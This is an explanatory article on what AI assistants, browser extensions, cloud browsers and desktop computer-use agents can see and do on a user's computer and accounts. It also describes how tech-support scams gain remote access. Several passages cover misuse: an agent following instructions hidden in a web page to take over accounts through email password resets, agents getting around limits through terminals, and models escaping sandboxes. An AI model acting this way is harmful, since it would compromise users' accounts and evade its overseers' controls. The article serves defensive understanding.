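In a typical tech-support scam, a criminal claims that something is wrong with the victim's computer and offers to fix it. The FBI puts reported losses from tech-support and customer-support fraud at $2.1 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of the more than $20 billion in reported losses from all online crime (*2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). Only investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, and business email fraud, at $3 billion, cost victims more.

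That figure doesn't show how often the criminals used remote access, since a caller can talk someone into sending money without connecting to their computer. It also leaves out victims who never complained to the FBI.

In an account first published in May 2024, Microsoft (2024) described how a criminal group, Storm-1811, used the remote-access version. The group signed people up for so many mailing lists that their inboxes flooded. Someone from the group then called, pretending to be from IT support, and offered to solve the spam problem. The victim opened Quick Assist, entered the caller's code, and allowed first screen sharing and then control. In several cases, the group then installed ransomware, which locks an organization's files until the organization pays.

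Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026) describes a November 2025 attack in which someone posing as IT support on Teams failed to persuade two employees before a third granted access through Quick Assist. The attacker then directed that employee to a fake login page, which collected their password and downloaded malware. Microsoft's investigators contained the attack early.

In April 2026, Microsoft reported that getting access this way often took less than a minute. In the attacks it described, the criminals later installed a commercial remote-management program on other computers in the organization, so they could still get in if someone removed their original malware.

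A brief support session can lead to lasting surveillance of the screen. Microsoft's *Impersonating IT support threat actors turn remote session into enterprise wide access* (2026) describes another campaign, in which attackers used the session to install a hidden program disguised as an update. The program started whenever the user signed in and let the attackers take repeated screenshots, shrink them and send them out. They put it in the user's own folders, where a program doesn't normally need administrator approval to install itself, so the secure desktop would have been little help.

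On the example desk, closing Quick Assist would end the visible session, but that other program could still take a screenshot of the bank balance the next time the user checked it.

The 2025 Zoom attacks relied on an even smaller mistake, approving a misleading prompt. A group known as ELUSIVE COMET invited people in the cryptocurrency business to fake media interviews and asked them to share their screens. An attacker then changed their display name to "Zoom" and requested remote control, so the prompt read "Zoom is requesting remote control of your screen" and looked like a message from the software. Anyone who approved it gave the attacker control of the mouse and keyboard, which was enough to install malware.

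Trail of Bits learned of the method when the group approached its CEO, who became suspicious because the supposed journalists refused to use email. Hackread's *Elusive Comet Attack* reports that Jake Gallen, the CEO of Emblem Vault, lost over $100,000 in digital assets after agreeing to a Zoom interview.

The attackers got control of the screen by getting victims to approve it, and none of them needed a flaw in Quick Assist, Teams or Zoom to do so. Microsoft emphasizes that Teams labels outside callers and lets users block them, and that victims went past "clearly presented security warnings." Trail of Bits puts more of the blame on the design, at least in Zoom's case, because the prompt resembles harmless ones and doesn't make the consequences clear.

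Trail of Bits has the better argument about Zoom. Letting participants choose the name that appears in a security prompt encourages this trick, and SANS, a security-training organization, notes that meeting platforms don't usually prevent duplicate names. Zoom also enabled remote-control requests by default. Microsoft's position is more reasonable for Quick Assist, where the victim has to open the program, enter a code and approve two prompts, although a convincing caller can still explain away each step.

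### Where a model comes in

Installing a remote-support tool doesn't let a chatbot in a browser tab see any more of the computer. During a session, the tool sends the screen image to the helper's computer, and the chatbot's page stays in its browser sandbox. A helper with full control could upload a file to the chatbot, such as a household budget, but the user could do that without the tool.

The model is more likely to be at the helper's end of the session. A support worker who sees an unfamiliar error message can take a screenshot of the session and ask a chatbot about it. A ChatGPT Appshot of the support window, for example, would include whatever the sharer has on screen. The sharer agreed to show the screen to a person, and would not learn from an ordinary support session that a model had received it too.

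Meeting assistants vary in what they collect. ChatGPT's record mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, works from a meeting's audio, so it would miss a bank balance on a shared screen unless someone read it aloud. In 2025, Microsoft began rolling out a feature that lets Copilot in Teams also use what participants show on the screen if the meeting is being recorded. If the user shared the whole monitor in such a meeting, Copilot could receive the budget and perhaps the sister's message, even though the chatbot in the user's browser received neither.

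Support companies are also starting to use AI models for part of the helper's job. TeamViewer offers AI-written summaries of support sessions, and in 2025 it introduced Tia, an AI agent intended to diagnose and fix routine IT problems. Such an agent may not need to see the screen, because support software can often read a computer's settings and error logs or run a repair script directly.

A general-purpose model could also use an ordinary support tool. If a helper let ChatGPT operate the program that displays the sharer's desktop, the model could see the bank's tab and click on it. The sharer's computer would treat that click like any other from the helper.

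## Extensions, browser assistants and remote browsers

An assistant can also work inside a browser, where it can access more than its own tab but not the whole desktop. Some assistants use the user's own browser, through an extension or a built-in sidebar. Others use a separate browser, either inside a chatbot's desktop app or on a computer in a data center. The information they can access depends mainly on which accounts the browser is signed in to.

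### What an extension can do

An extension is a small program that the browser runs alongside web pages. Its developer declares the permissions it needs, and Chrome warns the user about the more powerful ones during installation.

Site permissions let an extension run code in the pages of particular sites or all sites. According to Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, the warning for a single site is "Read and change your data on" followed by the site's name. The same-origin policy stops a chatbot's page from reading a bank's page, but an extension with permission for the bank's site can read the balance as text, even while another tab is in front. The narrower activeTab permission covers only the current tab, and only after the user clicks the extension.

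Tab capture gives an extension video and sound from a tab. The user must start the extension first, but Chrome doesn't show a picker for choosing what to share. According to Google's *chrome.tabCapture*, the capture continues when the tab moves to a different page. If someone starts it on a recipe page and later opens their bank account in the same tab, the extension also captures any balance shown on the page.

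Desktop capture can show an extension a window or a whole monitor, which could include the spreadsheet and the notification on the example desk. The user has to choose the source in a picker, but the extension decides which types of source the picker offers, according to Google's *chrome.desktopCapture*. An extension could therefore offer only whole monitors, which the W3C draft doesn't let a web page do.

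The debugging permission is the most powerful of the four within the browser. It gives an extension many of the functions of Chrome's developer tools, which programmers use to inspect and test web pages. According to Google's *chrome.debugger*, an extension can attach to one or more tabs, monitor their network traffic and change their contents. Google withholds some commands for security reasons, but the available ones include commands for page content, the accessibility tree, and mouse and keyboard input. An extension can use them to take a screenshot of a tab and then click something on the page. The click goes to the web page, so it can't press a button in the spreadsheet program.

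Chrome displays two warnings for this permission, according to Google: "Access the page debugger backend" and "Read and change all your data on all websites." Most people probably won't understand the first. The second is accurate, and the websites it covers include the user's bank.

### Claude and ChatGPT in the user's own browser

Claude in Chrome, an extension for paying users, opens Claude in a panel beside the page. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists 15 permissions, including permission to read the text of web pages, to switch between tabs, and to use the debugger, which Claude needs to click, type and take screenshots. The list doesn't include tab capture or desktop capture.

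Claude's side panel in Chrome can read the current tab with no further setup. If the user drags other tabs into Claude's tab group, the panel can work with all of them at once. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that the panel uses the user's existing logins, so it doesn't need a password for a site where the user is already signed in.

Suppose the user opens this panel on the example desk and asks whether they can afford a bicycle. The tab in front contains another chatbot, so Claude can read that conversation but not the bank balance. It could switch to the bank's tab, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says Claude asks for permission before accessing financial sites. If the user agrees, Claude can take a screenshot of the bank's page, and the balance becomes part of the conversation.

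The balance may then be stored in more places than the user expects. On most plans, the panel saves its conversations to the user's Claude account, where the user can reopen them on a phone or another computer. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automated safety check.

That check is part of the panel's default mode, "Automatically approve," in which Claude stops only when the check blocks an action or an action needs approval. Users can instead approve every action, or skip both the approvals and the check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude may not make purchases or financial transactions in any mode. But Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of the new panel says that Claude asks before making a purchase, which suggests that it can make one if the user agrees. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to assume that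 Claude might be able to spend money.

ChatGPT can work in Chrome through the Codex Chrome extension, named after OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation, Chrome's installation prompt may list the debugging permission and access to bookmarks, downloads, data on all websites, and the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. That history could include sites the user has opened only on a phone.

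OpenAI adds narrower controls. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site once, allow it permanently or refuse. It also asks every time before it uses the browsing history, and the user can't allow this permanently. OpenAI says it doesn't keep a complete record of what the extension does in Chrome, but it does store any page text and screenshots that become part of the conversation.

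OpenAI and Anthropic enforce these limits in their own software, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's list of desktop apps. Chrome has already given both extensions access to the bank's site.

ChatGPT can also answer questions from several tabs at once. In TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*, the writer opened tabs for a weather forecast, a museum, a pizza restaurant and a hiking guide, and asked for a plan for Saturday afternoon. ChatGPT suggested hiking before the showers arrived, then pizza, then the museum. That request was harmless, but someone who asks about "all of my open tabs" may have forgotten that one of them shows their bank account. The extension also works in Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (2026).

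Each extension can communicate with its own company's desktop app, which gives it access beyond the browser. Claude in Chrome needs that app to work with files on the computer. For ChatGPT to upload a local file through Chrome, the user has to turn on a separate setting, "Allow access to file URLs."

### Assistants built into the browser

A sidebar built into the browser doesn't need an extension's permissions. The browser loads and displays every page, so it can take the text of a tab, or a picture of it, and add that to the user's question. Whether it does so depends on the browser's maker and the settings it provides.

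Chrome's sidebar assistant is Gemini. Once a user opts in, opening Gemini shares the current tab by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. The user can add up to 10 other open tabs, including tabs in other windows, and a glowing underline marks each tab Gemini is using. Each new chat shares the current tab unless the user turns off "Share current tab by default." A separate setting, "Let Gemini browse for you," controls whether Gemini can carry out tasks on websites.

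On the example desk, Gemini would start with the chatbot's page and wouldn't receive the bank's. If the user switched to the bank's tab and opened Gemini there, it would get the balance by default.

Gemini may also receive more than the shared tab contains. If the user shares a Google Docs page, Gemini can read the whole document directly from their Google account. Someone who shared a tab with their household budget in Google Sheets might therefore share more of it than was on the screen.

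OpenAI also built a browser around ChatGPT, called Atlas, which it launched in October 2025 and retired on August 9, 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026), the company divided Atlas's functions between the Chrome extension and a browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users that uninstalling Atlas may not delete the data it stored.

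Atlas let users choose whether its agent could use their accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-in mode, in which ChatGPT could use sites where the user was already signed in, and a logged-out mode, in which it started without any of the user's cookies. It couldn't open other apps or the computer's files in either mode. Logged-out mode would have kept the agent from seeing the bank balance, even though the browser was running on the same computer.

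Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity have taken similar approaches. The Indian Express's *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* lists Perplexity's Comet and the AI features in Microsoft Edge among Atlas's competitors. When Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode in Edge in July 2025, users had to turn it on, and Copilot needed their permission to view all their open tabs. Comet, which launched the same month, has an assistant that can read the page beside it and work in accounts where the user is signed in. Either company may have changed its defaults since then, and the random-word test would show whether it has.

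### A browser in a data center

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a computer separate from the user's. The model can see a complete browser window there, click on things and fill in forms. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that this browser has its own cookies and logins and doesn't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords or extensions from the user's browser.

ChatGPT would not see any of the five things on the example desk through a remote browser. If it opened the bank's website there, it would get the same login page as a stranger.

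The user can give the remote browser access to an account by signing in. After a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, ChatGPT pauses and displays a secure form for the username and password. These go directly to the remote browser. The model operating the browser doesn't see them, but it can see the account once the user has signed in.

The login then lasts until it expires or the user clears the cloud browser's cookies, so ChatGPT might still be able to open the account days later. This is more likely with a shop or email account than with a bank, because many banks end a session after a few idle minutes. A bank may also block the cloud browser or ask for extra proof of identity because the login comes from an unfamiliar computer.

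Once the task has started, it doesn't depend on the user's computer. Closing a laptop would end a screen share, but the cloud browser can keep working and pauses only when it needs the user's input. By default, it asks before visiting each new site. OpenAI says the browser also asks for confirmation before making a payment or booking, even on a site the user has allowed.

ChatGPT may have personal information even when its cloud browser is empty, because it can combine the browser with apps the user has connected. In one of OpenAI's examples, it finds a package's details in a connected email account and then looks up the delivery on a tracking website.

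### A browser inside a chatbot's desktop app

The ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps each have a built-in browser. It runs on the user's computer, often in a panel next to the chat, so the user can see the same page as the model. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT's browser doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, which holds their cookies, extensions and settings. A user who is signed in to their bank in Chrome may therefore have to sign in again in ChatGPT's browser.

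Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* (August 2026) describes the browser as "Claude's browser, not yours," but it can import cookies from the user's own browser. A copied login cookie can often give access to an account without a password.

Anthropic has changed which sites the import includes by default. At launch, it left out banking, email and single sign-on sites (which log people in to other websites) unless the user selected them. By November, every site on the list started out selected, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. The list labels banking and email sites and puts them at the top, but the user has to deselect them to leave them out. Someone at the example desk who clicked through the import might accidentally give Claude the bank login, if the session hadn't expired. The earlier default was better, because few people need an assistant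 to start with access to their bank.

On Windows, Claude can import cookies only from Firefox. This may be because Chrome on Windows has made its cookies harder for other programs to read since 2024.

Any login in Claude's browser, whether imported or new, remains available to later Cowork sessions on that computer. Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts.

A model using ChatGPT's built-in browser can sometimes get information that isn't visible on the page. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a feature based on WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a site offer functions for AI models to use directly. The functions work with the user's signed-in session. If a bank offered one that added up last month's spending, ChatGPT could get the total without opening a statement. An arrow in the address bar shows when functions are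 available and turns blue while ChatGPT is using one. OpenAI warns that the functions may do things the page itself doesn't offer.

OpenAI's Computer Use plugin, if installed, lets ChatGPT operate desktop apps. Keeping the built-in browser separate from Chrome does not limit this access.

### Whose browser and whose accounts

A user choosing between these assistants needs to know whose browser the assistant uses and whose accounts are open in it. This matters more than whether the browser runs on the user's computer, because a built-in browser and a cloud browser can both start with no accounts logged in.

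| Assistant | Where the browser runs | Logins at the start | How it could get the bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or ChatGPT extension | User's computer | The user's own | The user lets it use the bank's site |
| Gemini in Chrome | User's computer | The user's own | The user opens it on the bank's tab or adds that tab |
| Browser in a desktop app | User's computer | None, unless imported | The user signs in again or imports the login |
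| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Data center | None | The user signs in again |

In every row of the table, the assistant can't see the spreadsheet, the password manager's window or the notification, because they are outside the browser. This limit protects very little for someone who works mostly in a browser. Many people keep their budget in a web spreadsheet and read their messages on a website, and an assistant in their browser could open both. Anthropic advertises Claude's ability to navigate Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs, and OpenAI recommends its extension for sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn.

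Access to email is especially risky because other websites use email to reset passwords. An assistant that can read and click in the user's mailbox could request a password reset from an online shop, open the emailed link and take over the account, unless the shop also requires a code from the user's phone. The assistant might do this because of a misunderstanding or because it followed instructions hidden in a web page.

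The assistant may not need to open the password manager to log in. If Chrome has filled in a saved password, an extension that can click may only have to press the login button. A newer integration with the password manager 1Password, in beta on macOS, lets Claude request a login, which the user approves with a fingerprint or another biometric check. 1Password then fills in the password without showing it to Claude, but Claude can still use the account afterwards.

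Anthropic recommends running Claude in a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Each Chrome profile has its own cookies and extensions. If Claude's extension is installed only in one profile and a bank's website is open in another, the extension can't read the bank's page, even when both windows are visible on the screen.

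## Computer-use agents on the desktop

An assistant that works only in a browser can't open a household budget in a desktop spreadsheet program. A computer-use agent can, because its client software captures the screen or a program's window and operates the mouse and keyboard. The model only receives the image and writes an instruction such as "click at this position," which the client carries out.

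### The loop

Google's *Computer Use* (2026), a guide for developers, compares this arrangement to function calling, in which a model writes a request and ordinary software runs it. Google supplies the model, and the developer supplies the software that carries out the actions. Suppose the user asks an agent to add a bicycle to the household budget. The client then repeats these steps:

1. It captures the screen or a window, and often shrinks the image.
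2. It sends the image to the model, along with the task and a record of the earlier steps.
3. It receives an action from the model, such as a click at a position, a scroll or some text to type.
4. It checks whether its rules allow the action, and asks the user first if they require that.
5. It has the operating system perform the action, waits for the program to respond and captures again.

The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of an action, or when the user stops it.

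The model gives positions in the image it received, so the client has to convert them to positions on the screen, much as a remote-support program converts a helper's clicks. It multiplies the horizontal position by the ratio of the screen's width to the image's width, and the vertical position by the ratio of their heights. If the laptop's screen is 2560 by 1440 pixels and the client sends a 1280 by 720 image of it, both ratios are 2, so a click at (640, 200) in the image lands at (1280, 400) on the screen.

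On the example desk, that is the left edge of the spreadsheet, which begins halfway across the screen. A client that didn't convert the coordinates would click at (640, 200), in the middle of the browser window. Shrinking the image also magnifies the model's errors. If the model aimed one pixel too far left in the image, the click would land two pixels too far left on the screen, in the browser instead of the spreadsheet.

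Small text can also become hard to read when a screenshot is shrunk. Claude Code captures a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen at 3456 by 2234 pixels and shrinks it to roughly 1372 by 887, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. The model receives less than a sixth of the pixels, and letters 30 pixels tall shrink to 12. Users can't change the target size, so Anthropic suggests enlarging the text in the program that displays it.

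The screenshot is also slightly out of date by the time the agent clicks. If a notification slides over a button after the capture, the click may open the sister's message instead. The next screenshot would probably show the mistake, but only after the message had opened.

Such mistakes are more likely in longer tasks. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never recovers from a failure, it completes a 30-action task about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). At 95% per action, that falls to 21%. Real agents do better than this simple model suggests because they can often notice a wrong click and try again, although they can't undo a click that sent an email.

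### What a 30-step task sends

A task with 30 actions produces 31 images, one before the first action and one after each. A live screen share at one image per second would send that many in about half a minute. But an agent can open menus, scroll and switch windows, so its images may show far more of the user's information than half a minute of an idle screen.

If the client captures the whole screen every eight seconds and a notification stays up for five, the chance that an image includes the notification is 5/8, or about 63%. If the client captures the screen every four seconds, at least one image is certain to include it.

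That image would show the model the sister's name and the first line of the message, which have nothing to do with the budget. The message also stays in the conversation after it disappears from the screen. Some clients resend all earlier images with each new request. If the notification appeared in the tenth image, such a client would send it 22 times by the end of the task. Other clients drop old images to save space.

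A notification can also contain a login code. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports Google's warning that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes displayed in desktop or messaging apps. Turning notifications off before the task starts prevents most of this exposure.

### Screenshots and the accessibility tree

An agent can also work from the accessibility tree. The client sends the model text such as "button, Save" instead of a picture of the button. The model replies with the control to press, which avoids the need to convert coordinates.

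A free tool from Vercel Labs, agent-desktop, gives coding agents this kind of access. It assigns each control a short reference and by default operates controls without moving the user's pointer. The technology site Starry Hope tested it with Claude Code on a small Safari extension that counts open tabs, after planting a bug that made the count one too low.

Claude Code loaded the extension through Safari's settings, opened its pop-up and read "2 tabs open", although the window had three. It then corrected one line of code, reloaded the extension and read the right number. It did all this through the tree, without a screenshot.

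Opening the pop-up took several tries, though. Safari's tree included the extension's toolbar button but offered no way to press it. The agent tried an ordinary pointer click, which agent-desktop blocks by default. The agent eventually moved the keyboard focus to the button and pressed the space bar, although on one attempt this opened a different menu.

The two methods differ in roughly these ways:

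| | Screenshots | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the budget | Visible cells, if the text is large enough | Exact contents, sometimes including cells off the screen |
| A chart in the budget | The whole picture | Perhaps only a label |
| Work for each step | The client sends an image, and the model estimates a position | The client sends text, and the model names a control |
| Speed | Slower, especially for many small actions | Usually faster, but large windows can produce very long trees |
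| Typical failure | Misread text or a click in the wrong place | A control with no label, no press action or no entry at all |

The methods fail on different things, so combining them makes sense. Google's *Gemini for macOS* explains that Gemini gets the visible contents of any window the user shares with it. If the user also grants the accessibility permission, Gemini can read full pages in the browser. The user presses the same keys to share the window in both cases, and so can easily forget that Gemini may also be getting the rest of the page.

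The method can also affect whether the user can keep working while the agent runs. OpenWork, which makes a smaller desktop agent, offers one mode that operates an app's controls and another that uses the mouse and keyboard. The mouse-and-keyboard mode requires the approved window to be in front and pauses if the user types or switches to another app. The other mode pauses only when the user does something in the app the agent is using.

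### Claude

Claude can operate desktop apps from Cowork, the part of its desktop app for longer tasks, and from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the feature is in beta for individual paying users on macOS and Windows.

Claude first looks for a connector, which exchanges data directly with a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there isn't one, it may use the browser built into its desktop app or the user's own Chrome. It operates the screen only if neither a connector nor a browser will work, because this is slower and leads to more errors. Anthropic gives the example of Slack messages, which take seconds to fetch through a connector but much longer to reach by clicking.

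The most precise tool can expose more private data than a less precise one. A connector to an email account may let Claude search years of messages, while a screenshot of one email shows only that email.

Before Claude uses an app for the first time, it asks the user for permission. Anthropic blocks some apps by default, including those for investing and cryptocurrency, and users can add others to a blocklist. On macOS 15 or later, Claude normally works in background windows without taking over the pointer or keyboard. It asks before taking over the full screen for the first time in a session. Users who want to watch it work on the main screen can choose "Full control".

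Claude Code hides other apps while it works and restores them when it finishes. Its permission prompt lists the apps it is requesting, the number of others it will hide, and any extra access, such as to the clipboard. Approval lasts for one session. The terminal window where the user gives Claude instructions stays visible, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots. The user can press Esc from anywhere to stop Claude.

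The prompt advises more caution with some apps than others. It describes a terminal as "equivalent to shell access," meaning that Claude could run commands there, and warns that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file. Claude Code also restricts the use of certain apps. Claude can click but not type in terminals and programming tools, and it can only view browsers.

If the browser on the example desk were view-only, Claude could see the front tab but couldn't click the bank's tab to bring it forward. If the user brought it forward, Claude could read the balance from a screenshot, though it still couldn't click anything in the account by mistake. Claude in Chrome, if the user has installed it, has separate rules and can switch tabs.

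### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT operate desktop apps. OpenAI first released it for Macs and excluded some European countries. By June 2026, it also worked on Windows and in the EU and UK, according to AI Radar's *Codex 操控电脑的三种方式*, a repost of a guide to the feature.

In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the example desk, ChatGPT opens a spreadsheet in Apple's Numbers and finds the categories that are over budget. ChatGPT asks before using each app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to skip the question in future tasks. This is convenient for a music player, but for a spreadsheet program the permission would also cover any files the user opens there later.

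The plugin can't operate terminals or ChatGPT's own coding agent. This keeps the agent from typing commands into a terminal window to get around limits that other parts of the software place on which files it may edit and which commands it may run. Claude Code's ban on typing in terminals addresses much the same problem. The plugin also can't approve the computer's privacy prompts or log in as an administrator, according to OpenAI.

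Google brought the feature to its Mac app on November 19, 2026. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an "isolated background window" with a live preview in the chat. The user chooses which apps Gemini can access, approves important actions, and can pause it. The feature is so far available only in English in the US. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* adds that it requires a paid plan and a Mac with an Apple processor.

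"Isolated" probably means that Gemini works without interrupting the user, not that it works on separate data. According to Engadget's *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app*, Gemini takes screenshots of the user's screen and can work with local files and the apps the user has approved. Nothing in Google's description suggests that it gets its own account or copy of the Mac.

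Gemini backs up the files it works on, but TechRadar reports that it deletes the backups when the user starts a new task, or after 24 hours at the latest. If Gemini overwrites last month's rent in the budget, the user can recover the old version that evening but perhaps not the following week. Backups also can't be used to recall a message or cancel an order.

### What "no sandbox" means

Anthropic says that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications." When Claude operates a spreadsheet program, the program runs as usual under the user's account, with the user's files and logins. It was designed for a person, so it generally treats Claude's clicks as the user's. A chatbot's web page, by contrast, runs in a process that can't open a budget spreadsheet on the user's computer, even if the page's code is hostile.

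Per-app approval is still useful because it determines which apps the client will let Claude see and operate. If the model misunderstands the bicycle question and tries to open the password manager, the client can refuse, no matter how confident the model is that it needs the app.

App approval doesn't limit what an agent can do within an approved app. In a spreadsheet program, an agent could probably use the Open menu to open any of the user's other spreadsheets. Approving a browser may give the agent access to every site where the user is signed in. One app can also start another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email, and the link opens in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. The client can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't prevent the page from loading. Some links, such as one that confirms a subscription, take effect as soon as the page loads.

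Approving one app also does not guarantee that the screenshots contain only that app. Anthropic warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the approved apps, and recommends closing sensitive files first. OpenAI gives similar advice. On the example desk, the user should quit the password manager, even though the spreadsheet covers it.

### Who enforces each limit

Makers often list their safeguards together, but some are much harder to get past than others. The operating system enforces some regardless of what the agent's client does, the client enforces others regardless of what the model does, and the rest depend on the model behaving as its developers trained it to.

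| Limit | What enforces it | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A password for changes to a Mac's privacy settings | macOS | A flaw in macOS, or a user who gives the agent the password |
| Approval for each app | The agent's client | A bug in the client, or an approved app that opens another |
| Blocked trading apps | The agent's client | The same things, or perhaps a trading website |
| Claude's avoidance of transferring funds | Training and instructions | A mistake, or hostile text that the model follows |

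Starry Hope's second test shows a safeguard built into macOS. The testers asked Claude Code to give a new screenshot app permission to record the screen. It opened the right page of System Settings with a command, then used the accessibility permission to find the app's switch and turn it on. macOS then displayed a password prompt. The agent stopped there because the testers had told it to, but agent-desktop couldn't have typed into the password field anyway.

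After a tester entered the password, the agent started the screenshot app, which saved a picture of the whole screen to the desktop. The agent then opened the picture. The password was required to change the settings but not for each later capture.

App approvals are only as reliable as the client that enforces them. A client that can record the whole screen may be able to capture the password manager even if its own rules forbid it. On a Mac, the new setting in macOS 27.3 would move part of the enforcement to the operating system.

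Training is the weakest of these protections, but it covers cases that a list of blocked apps can't. A client can easily block a trading app. It is much harder to write a rule that lets an agent fill in a delivery form but stops it from sending money through a similar form on the same website. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces, but says users shouldn't rely on this training instead of blocking sensitive apps. That is good advice, because a model that avoids transfers 99.9% of the time would still make some if thousands of people left it alone with their bank accounts.

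### Giving the agent its own desktop

Microsoft argues for stronger limits because "an agent cannot be its own security authority." In October 2025, the company presented agent workspace, which gives an agent its own Windows account and desktop on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares letting this account access files to sharing them with a relative who has an account on the same PC.

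The workspace runs in a separate Windows session, so the agent can click through its own windows while the user works in others. A separate session uses fewer resources than a second copy of Windows. Microsoft also committed to defending the workspace's boundary under its usual security rules, a much stronger assurance than a client's list of approved apps provides.

The separation was never complete, because an agent that can't open any of the user's files isn't much use. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders that agents could get read and write access to: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the feature made all six available. Later test versions asked for the user's consent and let them choose, for each agent, whether to allow access always, never or only after a prompt. The choice covered all six folders together,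 so a user couldn't give an agent access to Documents without also giving it access to Pictures.

Because Microsoft's agent ran under a separate account, Windows wouldn't sleep while the agent had an active conversation, and someone who tried to shut down the computer might see a warning that "someone else is still using this PC."

Agent workspace was off by default, only an administrator could turn it on, and it didn't become an ordinary Windows feature in that form. Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* still listed it as a private preview in May 2026. In June, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a broader system that developers can use to restrict their agents. MXC became generally available in October.

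MXC offers several kinds of container. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process containers, which restrict the files and network addresses that a piece of code can reach, and session containers, which keep the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Session containers are the closest successor to agent workspace. Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which would have suited background jobs better than clicking through windows. By October, Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* was describing session containers with their own graphical desktop where agents could use apps.

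Windows users can't put a chatbot into one of these containers themselves. The agent's developer has to build in support for them, or an employer has to require it. Clubic names GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex among the agents that support MXC, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Codex gets its own desktop when it operates apps. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement for coding agents in which the agent itself runs in the user's session, and only its tools and the code it runs may go into containers.

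The main drawback of a separate desktop is that the agent can't help with what is on the user's own screen. If the user asks, "Why is this cell red?" an agent in a session container can't see the cell. It can open the file from the Documents folder in its own copy of the spreadsheet program, but it won't get the user's unsaved changes. It also starts without the user's logins and may lack apps that the user installed only for their own account.

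Strict rules can also leave an agent stuck when it needs a file or service that nobody thought to allow. According to Clubic, MXC has a learning mode that blocks forbidden access but records each attempt, so the developer can see what the agent needed. Another mode records the attempts and lets them through, which is useful for testing but gives little protection if it is left on by accident.

### Virtual machines and separate computers

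A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running in a window on the real one. Starry Hope ran its tests in a virtual Mac and recommends that others do the same. If an agent damages the settings there, the user can delete the virtual machine and start again.

An agent running in a second system can't see the real desktop unless the user connects the two, for example through a shared folder or clipboard. But the user has to set up that system, give it memory and disk space, install the apps and copy files back and forth. That work is reasonable for testing an extension, but few people would do it to add one line to a budget.

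Microsoft is also working on much smaller virtual machines for riskier tasks, partly because language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. These virtual machines were still experimental in October.

A physically separate computer isolates the agent further, and the agent's screenshots don't show the user's own screen. An old laptop with no personal accounts would be enough. Organizations can also rent computers in a data center, for example through Windows 365 for Agents. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over one of these, the damage stays within a disposable machine.

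But businesses want their agents to use real accounts and internal systems. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that lets these cloud computers reach applications on a company's own network, and a more limited preview of machines that persist from one task to the next. Both features make the agents more useful, but they also mean that a compromised agent could do more harm than one on an empty machine that its owner deletes afterwards. If someone signs in to a bank on the separate computer, an agent there can still empty the account.

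### The bicycle question with an agent

Suppose the user asks an agent the original question, "Can I afford a new bicycle this month?" The table shows what each arrangement would give the agent. The entries for the two arrangements with approved apps assume that the agent works in the user's own session and that its client enforces the approvals correctly.

| On the desk | Spreadsheet approved | Spreadsheet and browser approved | Separate desktop on the same PC | Separate computer |
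|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | No | Once the bank's tab is in front | Only if the user signs in there | Only if the user signs in there |
| Household budget | Yes | Yes | The saved file, if the user shares its folder | Only if the user copies it there |
| Password manager | No | No | No | No |
| Sister's message | Perhaps, if the client captures the whole screen | Perhaps, if the client captures the whole screen | No | No |

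If the user has approved only the spreadsheet, the agent can read that they have 250 left for the month after rent and food. It may then ask for access to the browser to check the bank balance. Anthropic recommends against giving Claude access to banking apps, and approving the browser might also expose every other site open in it.

The user can also look at the bank's tab and type "my balance is 1,900." That gives the agent the number it was missing without giving it a way to spend the money.

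## Hostile instructions on the screen

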